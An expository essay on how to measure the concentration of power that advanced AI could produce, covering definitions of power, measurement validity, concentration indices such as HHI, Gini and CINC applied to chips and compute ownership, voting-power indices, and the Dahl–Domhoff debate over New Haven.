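# Measuring the concentration of societal power produced by advanced AI

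## What a measure of power concentration has to capture

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations can decide what happens in a society and most others cannot. Sociologists and political scientists have argued for generations about how to tell who holds power, and their debate is now useful for assessing the effects of advanced AI. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat users who want to shift power, notes that a United Nations advisory body lists power concentration among the risks of AI and that Anthropic, an AI developer, prohibits using its models to concentrate power illegitimately.

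Historically, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and citizens to comply. If enough of them refused, the attempt failed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that AI systems could do the work of all these people, which would remove the check their refusal provided. Large peaceful projects also depend on people's cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The leaders of such enterprises have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with an AI workforce.

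Advanced AI will not necessarily concentrate power. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1% of it. Competition could also keep capable models cheap and widely available, which would work against concentration. So it matters whether anyone could tell from evidence if power is becoming more or less concentrated.

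Measuring power concentration requires defining what counts as it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs proposed a definition with three parts. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough economic, political, military or "epistemic" power (control over facts and knowledge) to severely disempower a majority of people. Second, they use it to do so. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. These kinds of power closely resemble the four sources of social power that the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished in 1986 (ideological, economic, military and political). *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for balancing power among states, companies, people and AI, draws on Mann's four sources.

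Each part of the definition needs different evidence. Showing acquisition requires comparing the leading actors with their rivals, while showing disempowerment requires looking at everyone else. Entrenchment is harder to show because it concerns what would happen if people tried to undo the arrangement, and they may not have tried. A chart of one company's growing lead in chips is evidence only about acquisition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, likewise argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

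### Power and its parts

"Power" has two senses. Power *to* is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes it might want, whether or not anyone resists, such as a patient's ability to afford a doctor. Power *over* is an actor's ability to change what another does, believes or gets, such as an employer's ability to dismiss a worker. In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) treats power over as a special case of power to, because having others in one's power is one of the outcomes an actor may be able to bring about.

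The philosopher Peter Morriss argued in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* that lacking power and being in somebody else's power are separate complaints. If automation left millions of people unable to earn a living, they would have less power to get what they need even if nobody ever gave them an order. Lukes accepts the distinction but thinks Morriss draws it too sharply. When poor families cannot find decent housing in a large city, the cause may be thousands of uncoordinated decisions by lenders, developers and buyers. But Lukes argues that politicians who could remedy the shortage and do not are powerful in that respect. On his view, a measure that counted only commands and threats would miss these politicians' power.

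What a measure should capture also depends on its purpose. Morriss found three uses for the concept of power. The first is practical, as when an intelligence agency deciding whom to bribe needs to know who can do things for it. The second is moral, since people are not to blame for a harm they could not have prevented. The third is evaluating a whole society by how far its citizens can meet their own needs and how far they are free from the power of others. A list of the dozen most important people in AI could be enough for the agency, but Stead and Hobbs's definition includes a disempowered majority, so applying it requires evaluating the whole society.

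The standard vocabulary for describing a single power relation comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl thought the statement that the American President has some power over Congress was true but not very useful. A more complete statement specifies four things. The *base* is the resource the President can draw on, such as the right to nominate judges. The *means* is what the President does with it, such as promising judgeships to five key senators. The *scope* is the behaviour this affects, in this case whether the Senate overrides a presidential veto. The *amount* is how much difference the promise makes. Dahl illustrates it with a nine-in-ten chance that the veto will stand after such a promise, though his formula subtracts the chance that it would have stood anyway.

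The base and means of power belong to the person who holds it, while its scope and amount describe how other people respond. Dahl insisted that comparisons of power rest on the responses, and that analysts study bases and means in the hope of inferring those responses. He also insisted that the responses do not add up to one number. Dahl could bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half of the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl held that nobody can say which of them had more power without first deciding to treat students and drivers as comparable, and that only the purpose of a particular piece of research can justify that decision. Lukes adds that a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who cannot, and that saying so already involves a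 value judgement about which outcomes matter.

Power has no unit like the dollar, so a share of it is harder to define than a share of money. Every figure for the concentration of power is therefore a share of something that stands in for it, such as chips, revenue or votes won.

### Four approaches and two errors

Political scientists have looked for four kinds of proxies for power. The first is the resources an actor controls, such as money, soldiers or computing capacity. The second is whose wishes the outcome moves towards when people disagree. Critics of this second method objected that the most important contests may never take place, because someone has kept the question from coming up, so they study who controls the agenda. Lukes went further and asked who shapes what people want, since there is no conflict to observe when a population has learned to want what its rulers want.

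All four are open to one or both of two errors that Morriss described. One, which he called the vehicle fallacy, is mistaking the resource through which power works for the power itself. Lukes gives the example of Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States had overwhelming military force but did not get the results it wanted. The other, the exercise fallacy, is mistaking the use of power for the power itself. Lukes thinks Dahl and his followers committed it by equating power with winning decisions. Writers under an authoritarian government often censor themselves because they expect punishment, so the government doesn't need to act. A record of its decisions would then show very little of its power, even though that power was at its greatest. Similarly, an AI company on which a ministry had come to depend might never need to threaten to withdraw its service.

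Power, on this account, is a capacity. Resources and victories are both evidence of it, and neither is the thing itself.

Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that measuring power by counting resources, the "vehicle fallacy", is not a fallacy if the resources are measured relationally. What a sum of money enables its owner to do depends on how much everyone else has, so a measure that takes the distribution into account comes closer to measuring power. This argument supports the study of concentration, which uses shares rather than absolute amounts. But Dowding also concludes that strategic considerations, meaning how the holders would act towards one another, are part of the concept of power, and a list of shares leaves these out.

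### What makes a measure valid

A measure is valid if it captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier 2001) describes the steps at which a measure can fail to do this. A researcher starts with the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word such as power, and settles on one explicit definition. The researcher then chooses an indicator, which is a rule for assigning scores, and uses it to produce the scores. Validity is about whether the indicator's scores can be interpreted in terms of the definition. Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep this question separate from whether the definition is a good one.

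*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 participants using the Delphi method, which questions a panel of experts in repeated rounds. One anonymous participant found the economic data on AI inconclusive but considered the top ten companies' current share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fairly conclusive. Most of the ten are AI companies. The participant thought this share showed that centralisation is already under way, although it might turn out to be a bubble.

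Adcock and Collier would first check whether the indicator's content omits part of the definition or includes something outside it. They cite the sociologist Pamela Paxton, who noticed that several scholars defined democracy by universal suffrage and then scored countries on whether men could vote. The stock-market figure has similar gaps. It leaves out governments, armies and every company not listed on an American exchange, and it does not measure disempowerment or entrenchment. It also includes investors' guesses about future profits.

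The next check is whether indicators of the same concept agree with one another (convergent validation) and agree less well with indicators of a different concept (discriminant validation). Kenneth Bollen found that voter turnout correlated only weakly with other proposed indicators of democracy, and concluded that turnout measures political participation rather than democracy. Agreement can also be misleading, because two indicators may rise together when both measure something other than the intended concept. During an investment boom, this could easily happen with AI companies' share of the stock market and their spending on chips.

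In nomological validation, Adcock and Collier's last test, researchers take a causal claim they already consider reasonably well established and check whether it still holds when they score the cases with the new indicator. This is the hardest of the three tests to carry out for AI and power because there are so few settled findings to start from.

### Who is counted

Even a valid indicator yields a figure for concentration only after somebody has chosen a set of holders. Take five companies with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of some resource. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to describe how concentrated a market is, is the sum of the squared shares:

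HHI = 40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,850

The index runs from near 0, for very many equal holders, to 10,000, for a single holder. Squaring gives large holders extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the *effective number* of holders, the number of equal holders that would produce the same score. Here the effective number is about 3.5.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality instead. It equals the sum of the differences in percentage share between every pair of holders, divided by 100 times the number of holders. The ten pairs among the five companies differ by 180 percentage points in total, so the Gini is 180 / 500 = 0.36. A value of 0 means perfect equality, and a value close to 1 means that very few holders have almost everything.

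Adding 95 people who hold nothing changes no one's holdings. The HHI stays at 2,850 because the newcomers' shares, and therefore their squares, are zero. But each newcomer differs from the five companies by 100 points in total, which adds 19,000 to the sum of differences and raises the Gini to 19,360 / 20,000, or about 0.97.

| Set of holders | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 2,850 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
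| The same five and 95 people with nothing | 2,850 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| One company with everything and 99 people with nothing | 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The five, with the two largest under one owner | 5,250 | 1.9 | 0.50 |

The HHI therefore cannot detect a disempowered majority, which is the second part of Stead and Hobbs's definition. The Gini can, but once the set includes many people with nothing, it is already near its ceiling. People who fear a takeover would most want to detect a single company replacing five rivals, yet that raises the Gini only from 0.97 to 0.99.

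Published figures depend on the same choice. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure power in networks, reports a finding that less than 2% of shareholders are enough to control more than 80% of the world's listed capital. Counting those shareholders as a percentage of all adults, instead of all shareholders, would give a far smaller figure with no change in who owned what.

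Abeltino and colleagues also warn that the HHI counts only direct shares. If one investor controls both of the two largest companies, perhaps through a chain of other firms, the index is 5,250 rather than 2,850, but an analyst who has not traced the chain will miss this. The index also omits the coalitions that holders could form, so Dowding's strategic considerations are relevant here. If the five companies vote by share and need more than half to win, the company with 30 percent and the company with 15 percent can each turn a losing group of the others into a winning one in five of the sixteen possible cases. They therefore have equal voting power, although one has twice the share of the other.

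A measure also has to specify whether the holders of power are organisations or people. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post by the 80,000 Hours article's author, reports that some people working on the problem mostly fear the chief executive of an AI company, while others mostly fear a head of state. Both are individuals inside large organisations that now depend on thousands of employees. If AI systems replaced those employees and left each of the five companies controlled by one person, the HHI for the companies would still be 2,850.

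## Counting resources: compute, capital, models and market share

Resources are the easiest evidence of power to collect. The chips, data centres and sales behind advanced AI leave records, so analysts can count them the same way every quarter. They can also count resources before anyone uses them, which could give early warning of a takeover. Anyone planning to use AI to take over would probably need access to a great deal of computing capacity first, whereas a record of political victories would reveal the takeover only once it had begun to succeed. People who measure power this way accept that resources are only what Dahl called the base of power, but they argue that large differences in the base are worth knowing about early.

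### National capability

Scholars of war have the longest experience with such counts. Most of them use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), according to *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook. The index combines six quantities: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. For each one, the analyst divides a country's amount by the world total. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

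CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A country with 5% of the world's military spending, 15% of its soldiers, 30% of its iron and steel, 15% of its energy use, 20% of its people and 11% of its city dwellers would score 0.16, the average of the six shares. A country with 100% of all six would score 1. Using shares also makes distant years easier to compare. The spending figures are in British pounds up to 1913 and in dollars from 1914, according to the documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool for conflict data, but the currency cancels out when a country's spending is divided by the world total. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the data set behind the index, covers 1816 to 2022.

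J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the index in 1972 and used it to test whether the great powers fought more when a few of them held most of the capability. They found that concentration was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. Because the relationship reversed, the index does poorly on Adcock and Collier's nomological test, although the theory linking concentration to war could be at fault instead.

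A simpler test is whether the side with more resources wins. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied 196 wars over two centuries and found that the stronger side lost more than a quarter of them. The American Interest's *What Is Power?* (2009) cites his work as evidence that the standard measures cannot reliably predict victory. A success rate of about 70% is better than chance, but these were lopsided wars, in which resources should have mattered most.

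Michael Beckley, another political scientist, thinks it is a mistake to measure power by gross resources. A poor and populous country uses much of its output to feed, police and protect its own people, so it can direct little of it at a rival. Beckley therefore subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains in reviewing his book. As a shortcut, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, one with a billion people and the other with 50 million. GDP per head is $1,000 in the first and $20,000 in the second, so the smaller country scores 20 times as high on Beckley's index. The larger country would tend to score higher on CINC, because total population and urban population each make up a sixth of that score.

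In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley tested his index on two centuries of wars and disputes involving great powers, and it identified the winners more accurately than gross indicators did. This is good evidence that costs matter but weaker evidence for his formula, since Beckley already knew the outcomes and multiplication is only one of many ways to discount for population.

The choice of index affects how many great powers there appear to be. Beckley's book calls the United States the world's sole superpower. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind, 2024) argues that China's rise has made the world bipolar.

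### Wealth among individuals

Resource measures can also rank people. In *Wealth, Income, and Power*, the sociologist Domhoff uses the distributions of wealth and income in the United States as indicators of power. Jeffrey Winters and Benjamin Page built a Material Power Index, in which the average American in the bottom 90% scores 1 and richer people score multiples of that. Winters reported the results in *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011). The people at the very top scored just over 10,000 by income and 30,000 by wealth, or 50,000 if home equity was left out. The weakest people he counts as oligarchs scored between 125 and 200.

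Winters argues for the index partly on the grounds that tens of thousands of ordinary citizens would have to organise, and stay organised, to match what one very rich person can spend alone. The rich also share an interest in defending their wealth, but they disagree about abortion or immigration as much as everyone else does. So the index is meant to capture power of limited scope, mainly over taxes and other threats to large fortunes.

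Winters's main test is the history of the American income tax. In 1913 the tax fell only on the top 1% of earners, and by 1918 its highest rate had reached 77%. The richest taxpayers hired lawyers and lobbied legislators, and many stopped filing. In 1921, people earning more than $1 million a year filed at a tenth of the 1916 rate. Congress cut their taxes that year and twice more by 1926, and shifted part of the burden to the affluent people just below them. That group was about a hundred times as large and had education and political skill, but its members scored only four to seven on the index. The episode fits the theory well, but Winters also notes that oligarchs had less influence during deep crises and wars, even though their scores were still far above everyone else's.

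Winters does not claim that the scores measure political power. He writes that a person with $1 billion to spend on politics may not be a thousand times as powerful as a person with $1 million, because no formula converts money into power. The scores also depend heavily on the groups compared. In a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Winters said that the average member of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans, had 140,000 times the wealth of the median American. The rise from 30,000 partly reflects growing fortunes, but the earlier ratio used the average of the bottom 90% for comparison. The median person is usually poorer than that average, so switching to the median would raise the ratio even if nobody's wealth had changed.

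### Concentration along the AI supply chain

The same choice of what to compare arises with AI, because different companies lead at different steps of making and selling it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia, which designs AI chips, had 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. They also report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

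Ownership of the finished chips is more spread out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. These figures use a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In that unit, Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Dividing the other 46% among these four in proportion gives them roughly 17.4, 12.4, 11.2 and 5%. The HHI for the five is then:

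HHI = 25² + 17.4² + 12.4² + 11.2² + 5² ≈ 1,230

The owners of the remaining 29% would add at most about 140, provided none is larger than Oracle. For the two chip layers, the lower figure in the table applies if the leader's rivals are all tiny, and the upper figure applies if the leader has only one rival.

| Layer | Largest holder | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design (sales by value) | Nvidia, 83% | 6,890–7,180 | 1.4 |
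| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100–8,200 | 1.2 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google, about 25% | 1,230–1,370 | 7–8 |

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. By that standard, the two chip layers are extremely concentrated and the ownership of compute is not, so a writer could alarm or reassure readers with accurate figures by choosing which layer to report. Ownership looks much more concentrated when grouped by country. The five companies all have their headquarters in the United States, so the country would hold at least 71% of the total and the HHI would be above 5,000.

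Published shares sometimes conflict even within a layer. Stead and Hobbs state that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity, but the figures above give them about 55%. Estimates of the trend have also been revised. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the five companies' share had risen from around 60% at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds. Its newer series starts at 63%, and this upward revision of about three percentage points is more than a third as large as the total rise in the newer series.

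The layers also depend on one another, and an HHI for a single layer doesn't reflect the bargaining between them. Around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025 came from the same five companies, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A seller with few rivals and a few very large customers is in a weaker position than its market share suggests, especially when some of those customers can make their own chips. Google already gets about three-quarters of its computing capacity from chips it designed.

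Owning compute is also different from using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A table of owners would put them near zero. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic was probably using more than 1 million. That would be 8 or 9% of the world total for OpenAI and at least 5% for Anthropic. Google and Meta use some of the chips they own to select advertisements and recommend posts, which may also give them power, but of a different kind from training the most capable model.

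Comparisons between countries depend just as much on which resource is counted. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts AI investment in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Yet it counts 85 publicly funded or owned AI supercomputers in China and 41 in all of North America. The two countries' best models are closer in quality than either comparison would suggest. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

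### Development, service and control

Measuring concentration in these layers may not show who decides what AI systems do. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024), a forum post, separates three kinds of concentration that people tend to conflate: a few organisations may develop the most capable models, a few may offer those models as a service, and a few may control the tasks that the systems carry out. Each can occur without the others. For example, three developers could license their models to hundreds of service providers, or a single provider could let a billion customers set their own tasks. According to the post, development was becoming concentrated and services were consolidating in 2024, while control remained spread among many users.

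One commenter objected that whoever develops or hosts a model can cut off everyone else, so users control it only for as long as the company allows. The author replied by comparing AI with Amazon's rented servers. Amazon has final control over its machines in a conflict, but it needs its customers' money and lets them run nearly anything. Contracts and law could similarly protect AI users. The author conceded that observers might mistake such an arrangement for decentralised control when a company, or a government able to nationalise it, had been in control all along.

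The reply holds only while providers need their customers. A company that could earn more by keeping its best model to itself would have much less reason to respect customers' freedom. So a count of users can show how widely people use AI, but to find out whether they control it, we also need to know what would happen if the provider withdrew the service.

Open-weight models reduce the power of developers more than that of the owners of compute. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running and retraining it, and the developer cannot take the copy back, so many companies may provide the service even if development stays concentrated. But users still need chips. The large cloud companies host open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so a small business that switches from a closed model to an open one may still rent from the same owner.

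Open-weight models make market shares harder to calculate. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers four possible measures: turnover, web traffic, downloads and the volume of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private server may pay its developer nothing and never visit its website, and a single download may go unused or serve a million people. Data that cover the whole market in comparable units are hard to find, so Thomas concludes that analysts should assess competition directly where they cannot establish shares, and that they need surveys to do so.

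### Adding movement to market shares

Competition authorities have long relied on market shares despite such problems. Schrepel and Auer's (2026) introduction to a *Special Issue* of the *Network Law Review* points out that in many countries a share above some threshold can make a company legally dominant, and a concentration index can decide whether a merger gets a closer look. But the International Competition Network's *Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024) describes market share as indirect proof of market power, which authorities combine with evidence on how hard it is for rivals to enter and grow.

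Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that market share is an especially unreliable measure of market power in digital markets. Many products are free, switching is easy and people use several rival services at once, so customers can move abruptly. His examples include the entry of Grok and DeepSeek into AI. The usual alternative is to compare a company's prices with its costs, but serving one more digital customer costs almost nothing, and there is no good way to include the cost of developing a product that keeps changing.

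His examples show that a large share of model use can be fragile. They are weaker evidence about the layers beneath, such as computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, Grok's developer, xAI, was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the computing capacity it used. xAI's entry is evidence that the market is open to the small group of people who can afford enormous data centres.

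In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (November 2026), Reiko Aoki of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University proposes a dashboard of six indices to take such movement into account: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching and access to strategic inputs. For AI models, entry and scaling would cover whether new developers appear and grow, market mobility how often companies change places, and switching how easily customers can change supplier. Strategic inputs would include chips and data. Aoki is most concerned with whether newcomers can still challenge the leaders and whether the leaders can shut them out.

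Market mobility measures whether the same company stays in the lead, which annual HHI does not. Suppose that each year one of five companies has 80% of a market and the others have 5% each. The HHI is 6,500 every year, whichever company leads. If the same company leads for five years, the HHI of average shares over the whole period is also 6,500. If each company leads for one year, each averages 20% and the HHI for the period is 2,000. This difference matters for assessing entrenchment, the third part of Stead and Hobbs's definition.

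The dashboard still measures competition among suppliers. Five companies could overtake one another every year while most people lost their influence over all five. Aoki also lets the weights on the six indices differ across technologies and over time, which is sensible for a regulator examining one market but makes it difficult to compare scores over long periods. If a combined score rose between 2026 and 2030, part of the rise could come from a change in the weights.

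### Weights, costs and boundaries

Every combined measure has this problem to some degree. CINC gives a percentage point of the world's population the same value as a percentage point of its military spending, and no theory of power justifies weighting them equally. However, *What Is Power?* reports a finding by RAND, a research institute, that complicated formulas almost always rank countries in the same order as a single variable such as GDP or military spending. The essay treats this as a reason to give up the formulas, but their defenders can reply that it also shows the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking.

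The defence is much weaker for AI companies. Large countries tend to have more of everything, whereas Nvidia dominates chip design, Google owns the most compute and OpenAI rents nearly all the compute it uses. Nvidia comes first if chip sales get most of the weight, and Google comes first if ownership of compute does. Publishing a separate figure for each layer is sounder, but it gives up the single ranking that made the index attractive.

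Technology also changes which resources matter. Iron and steel were a good guide to military strength in 1900, but CINC still gives them a sixth of the score, and by 2012 it ranked China well above the United States. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a RAND book, instead looks at technology, enterprise, skills and finance, along with how well a state performs. Compute could also become a poorer guide to power if better algorithms let developers train strong models on far fewer chips. Choosing a unit also requires a judgement about what matters. Epoch AI converts chips into H100s by their peak speed at one kind of arithmetic, so a Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 H100s, whatever its performance on a particular job. Analysts can update the list of resources and the conversion rates, as price statisticians update their basket of goods, but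 they then have to recalculate earlier years or accept a break in the series.

Beckley's complaint about gross totals applies to AI as well. A data centre may be collateral for a loan, belong partly to outside investors, or have its capacity promised to customers. Epoch AI warns against using its ownership figures for financial analysis. If a cloud company owns 3 million H100-equivalents and has rented out 2 million on long contracts, it can use only 1 million itself without breaking those contracts. Net figures would be more informative, but nobody has yet tested them for compute with a test like the one Beckley ran on wars. They would also rest on an assumption about power, that the owner would honour its contracts in a crisis.

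Market share also depends on which chips count as part of the market. If Google gets three-quarters of its 25% of the world's AI compute from its own chips, those chips make up about 19% of the total, which leaves Nvidia with at most 81%. Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's chips reduce that further. An analyst who counted only chips on open sale would exclude much of this capacity and get a higher share for Nvidia. A developer looking for a supplier cares about what is on sale, while a government assessing the total capacity under one company's control would also count chips that never reach the market. Defenders of resource measures answer that using the same boundary over time still shows a trend, even if people disagree about the level.

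It is less certain whether trends in resources can warn of what is coming. Kitchen argues in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that scholars built indices such as CINC to explain broad historical patterns, with mixed success, and that policy analysts have misused them to make forecasts. Chip counts can be misused in the same way. They are best suited to ruling things out. If a plan required a quarter of the world's AI compute, very few companies could attempt it alone, and a table of who owns the compute would show which ones. The table would not show which companies could rent that much or which governments could seize it.

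## Observing who gets their way

Legislators might rewrite a law to suit one AI company and ignore another that owns the same number of chips. People who measure power by outcomes would say the first company has more power, because they define power as getting one's way and treat chips only as a reason to expect it. Their method can also find power that a count of resources would miss, such as that of a mayor with a small budget who persuades everyone else to back a plan.

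An outcome that suits someone does not by itself show that they have power. Measuring power requires knowing both what people did and what they would have done otherwise. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They would all comply, but nobody would think he had power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who makes traffic turn off a road does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have stayed on it.

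### Dahl's formula

Dahl wrote the difference between the two as M, from the German word *Macht*:

M = P(response if A acts) − P(response if A does not act)

Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance if the President does not. Then M, the difference between the two, is 0.3. If the chance were 0.4 either way, M would be 0, even if the Senate voted as the President wanted. M is negative when asking for something makes it less likely to happen. Dahl gives the example of a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday, but who reliably goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

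The act also has to come before the response. Dahl describes a company whose top officials immediately comply when the president announces new policies. But every policy turns out to have come from the head of the sales department. An analyst who started recording at the announcement would wrongly credit the president.

### Ranking the senators

To apply the formula to a legislature, Dahl assumed that a senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Call the chances that the bill passes in these three cases p₁, p₂ and p₃. The senator's power when working for a bill is p₁ − p₃, and the power when working against one is p₃ − p₂. Adding them gives:

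M* = (p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂

The chance that the bill passes when the senator does nothing cancels out, which is useful because voting records don't show who did nothing before the vote.

Dahl, James March and David Nasatir used a related measure to rank the 34 US senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, comparing them in pairs. Senator George, for instance, ranked above Senator Knowland if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill that George favoured and Knowland opposed than a bill on which their positions were reversed. They ranked the senators separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy, and the two lists differed a good deal, which a single ranking would have hidden. George, Hoey and Maybank were in the top group on both lists. Green was near the top on foreign policy but near the bottom on taxes, and Millikin's positions were roughly the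 reverse.

The three researchers had no record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves as a substitute. Dahl saw a serious problem with this. A senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way will get the highest possible score, even though the Senate has power over the senator. Dahl called this senator a chameleon. He also described a satellite, who follows a powerful colleague and gets the same rank as that colleague. If Hoey had always copied George, the method could not have distinguished between them.

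Observations of what senators did before the vote would solve the problem, but Dahl doubted that many existed. He added that if they did not exist for the Senate, which keeps unusually good records, they were unlikely to exist elsewhere. A company that publicly endorsed only the AI bills it expected to pass would present the same problem.

### Power under the voting rules

One way to avoid the chameleon problem is to ignore how people vote and look only at what the rules allow. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index of this kind in 1954. In their model, the members of a body join in support of a proposal one at a time. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota needed to pass it. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

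Take a company in which A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, with a quota of 51. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A's index is 4/6, and B and C have 1/6 each. B has 49 votes and C has one, but they are equally powerful because either can form a majority with A, and they cannot form a majority without A.

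At Meta, votes and ownership diverge. Mark Zuckerberg owned roughly 14% of the company in 2025 but had about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Anyone with more than half the votes is pivotal in every order, so his index is 1 and everyone else's is 0. If each share carried one vote and all the other shareholders were small, he would be pivotal only when the shareholders ahead of him held between 36% and 50% of the votes. That range covers 14 of the 86 percentage points held by the others, so his index would be 14/86, or about 0.16. The HHI is about 200 for share ownership, again assuming the other shareholders are small, and 10,000 for actual voting power.

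If he sold enough shares to cut his votes from 60% to 40%, the index would fall only to 40/60, or two-thirds. Small shareholders would have to unite almost completely to outvote him.

The index measures a capacity, so it avoids what Morriss called the exercise fallacy. A founder who has never had to outvote anybody still scores 1. However, it treats every order in which voters could join a coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a board or parliament with lasting alliances. It also covers only one voting body at a time, so Zuckerberg's score describes his control over shareholder votes at Meta, not what Meta can get a government or its users to do.

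### New Haven

Many important decisions do not involve a formal vote, so researchers have to reconstruct them from interviews and documents. Dahl did this for New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). He was partly responding to Floyd Hunter, who had asked leaders in Atlanta which ten of forty people they would choose to decide on a project for the city. Hunter concluded that a small group of business leaders ran Atlanta. Dahl objected that the question did not distinguish between issues such as local taxes, schools and new industry, so it could not show whether the same people were powerful on all of them.

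In New Haven, Dahl therefore studied decisions in three areas: party nominations, public education and urban renewal (a federally funded programme for clearing and rebuilding parts of cities). He listed 238 "economic notables", such as bank directors and the heads of companies with valuable property, and checked whether any of them had shaped the decisions. Party leaders chose the candidates for mayor. Economic notables had no role in eight decisions about schools, which ranged from eye tests to teachers' promotions. Business people were much more active in urban renewal, but Dahl found that the committee many of them sat on did little more than approve the plans of the mayor, Richard Lee.

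Dahl concluded that the economic notables were just one of many groups whose members occasionally influenced the city. Money, social standing, knowledge and public office were unequally distributed, but no group had all of them. His account became the leading example of pluralism, the view that power in American democracy is spread among competing groups.

Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* disputes most of this. Domhoff had access to archives that Dahl had not used and to Dahl's own interview transcripts, which Dahl shared with him. He argues that business leaders and Yale University backed urban renewal earlier and more strongly than anyone else, and that it took off in 1954 and 1955 because of changes in federal law and state decisions. By the time Dahl began his research in 1957, the mayor's office was running almost the whole programme. If Domhoff is right, Dahl made the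 mistake he had himself described, and credited the mayor with other people's ideas.

Domhoff also thinks the school decisions were too minor to reveal much. Most of the economic notables lived in the suburbs or sent their children to private schools. They cared about the cost of the public schools, and a Board of Finance made up mostly of business people controlled that spending.

Domhoff is a committed opponent of pluralism, but his criticism about timing does not depend on his wider theory, and he accepts that Lee and his aides were very important in carrying out the programme. Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also criticises the pluralists, arguing that their assumptions continued to override what they could observe during the 1960s.

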